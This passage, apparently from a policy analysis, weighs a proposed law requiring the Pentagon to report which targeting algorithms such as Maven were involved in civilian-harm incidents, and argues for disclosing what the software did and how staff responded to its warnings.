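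The proposal has two weaknesses. It would apply only to harm that the Pentagon acknowledges, and the Pentagon has often counted far fewer civilian deaths than outside groups. It could also produce uninformative answers, because Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran and a list of the algorithms involved might name it for every incident. Congress would learn more if the law required the Pentagon to state what the software had done, such as nominating the building, ranking it or warning about it, and how staff had responded. Some details would have to stay in a classified annex, because an enemy could use them to imitate a protected site. The Pentagon could probably publish the number of warnings, the number that staff overruled and the number that later proved correct.
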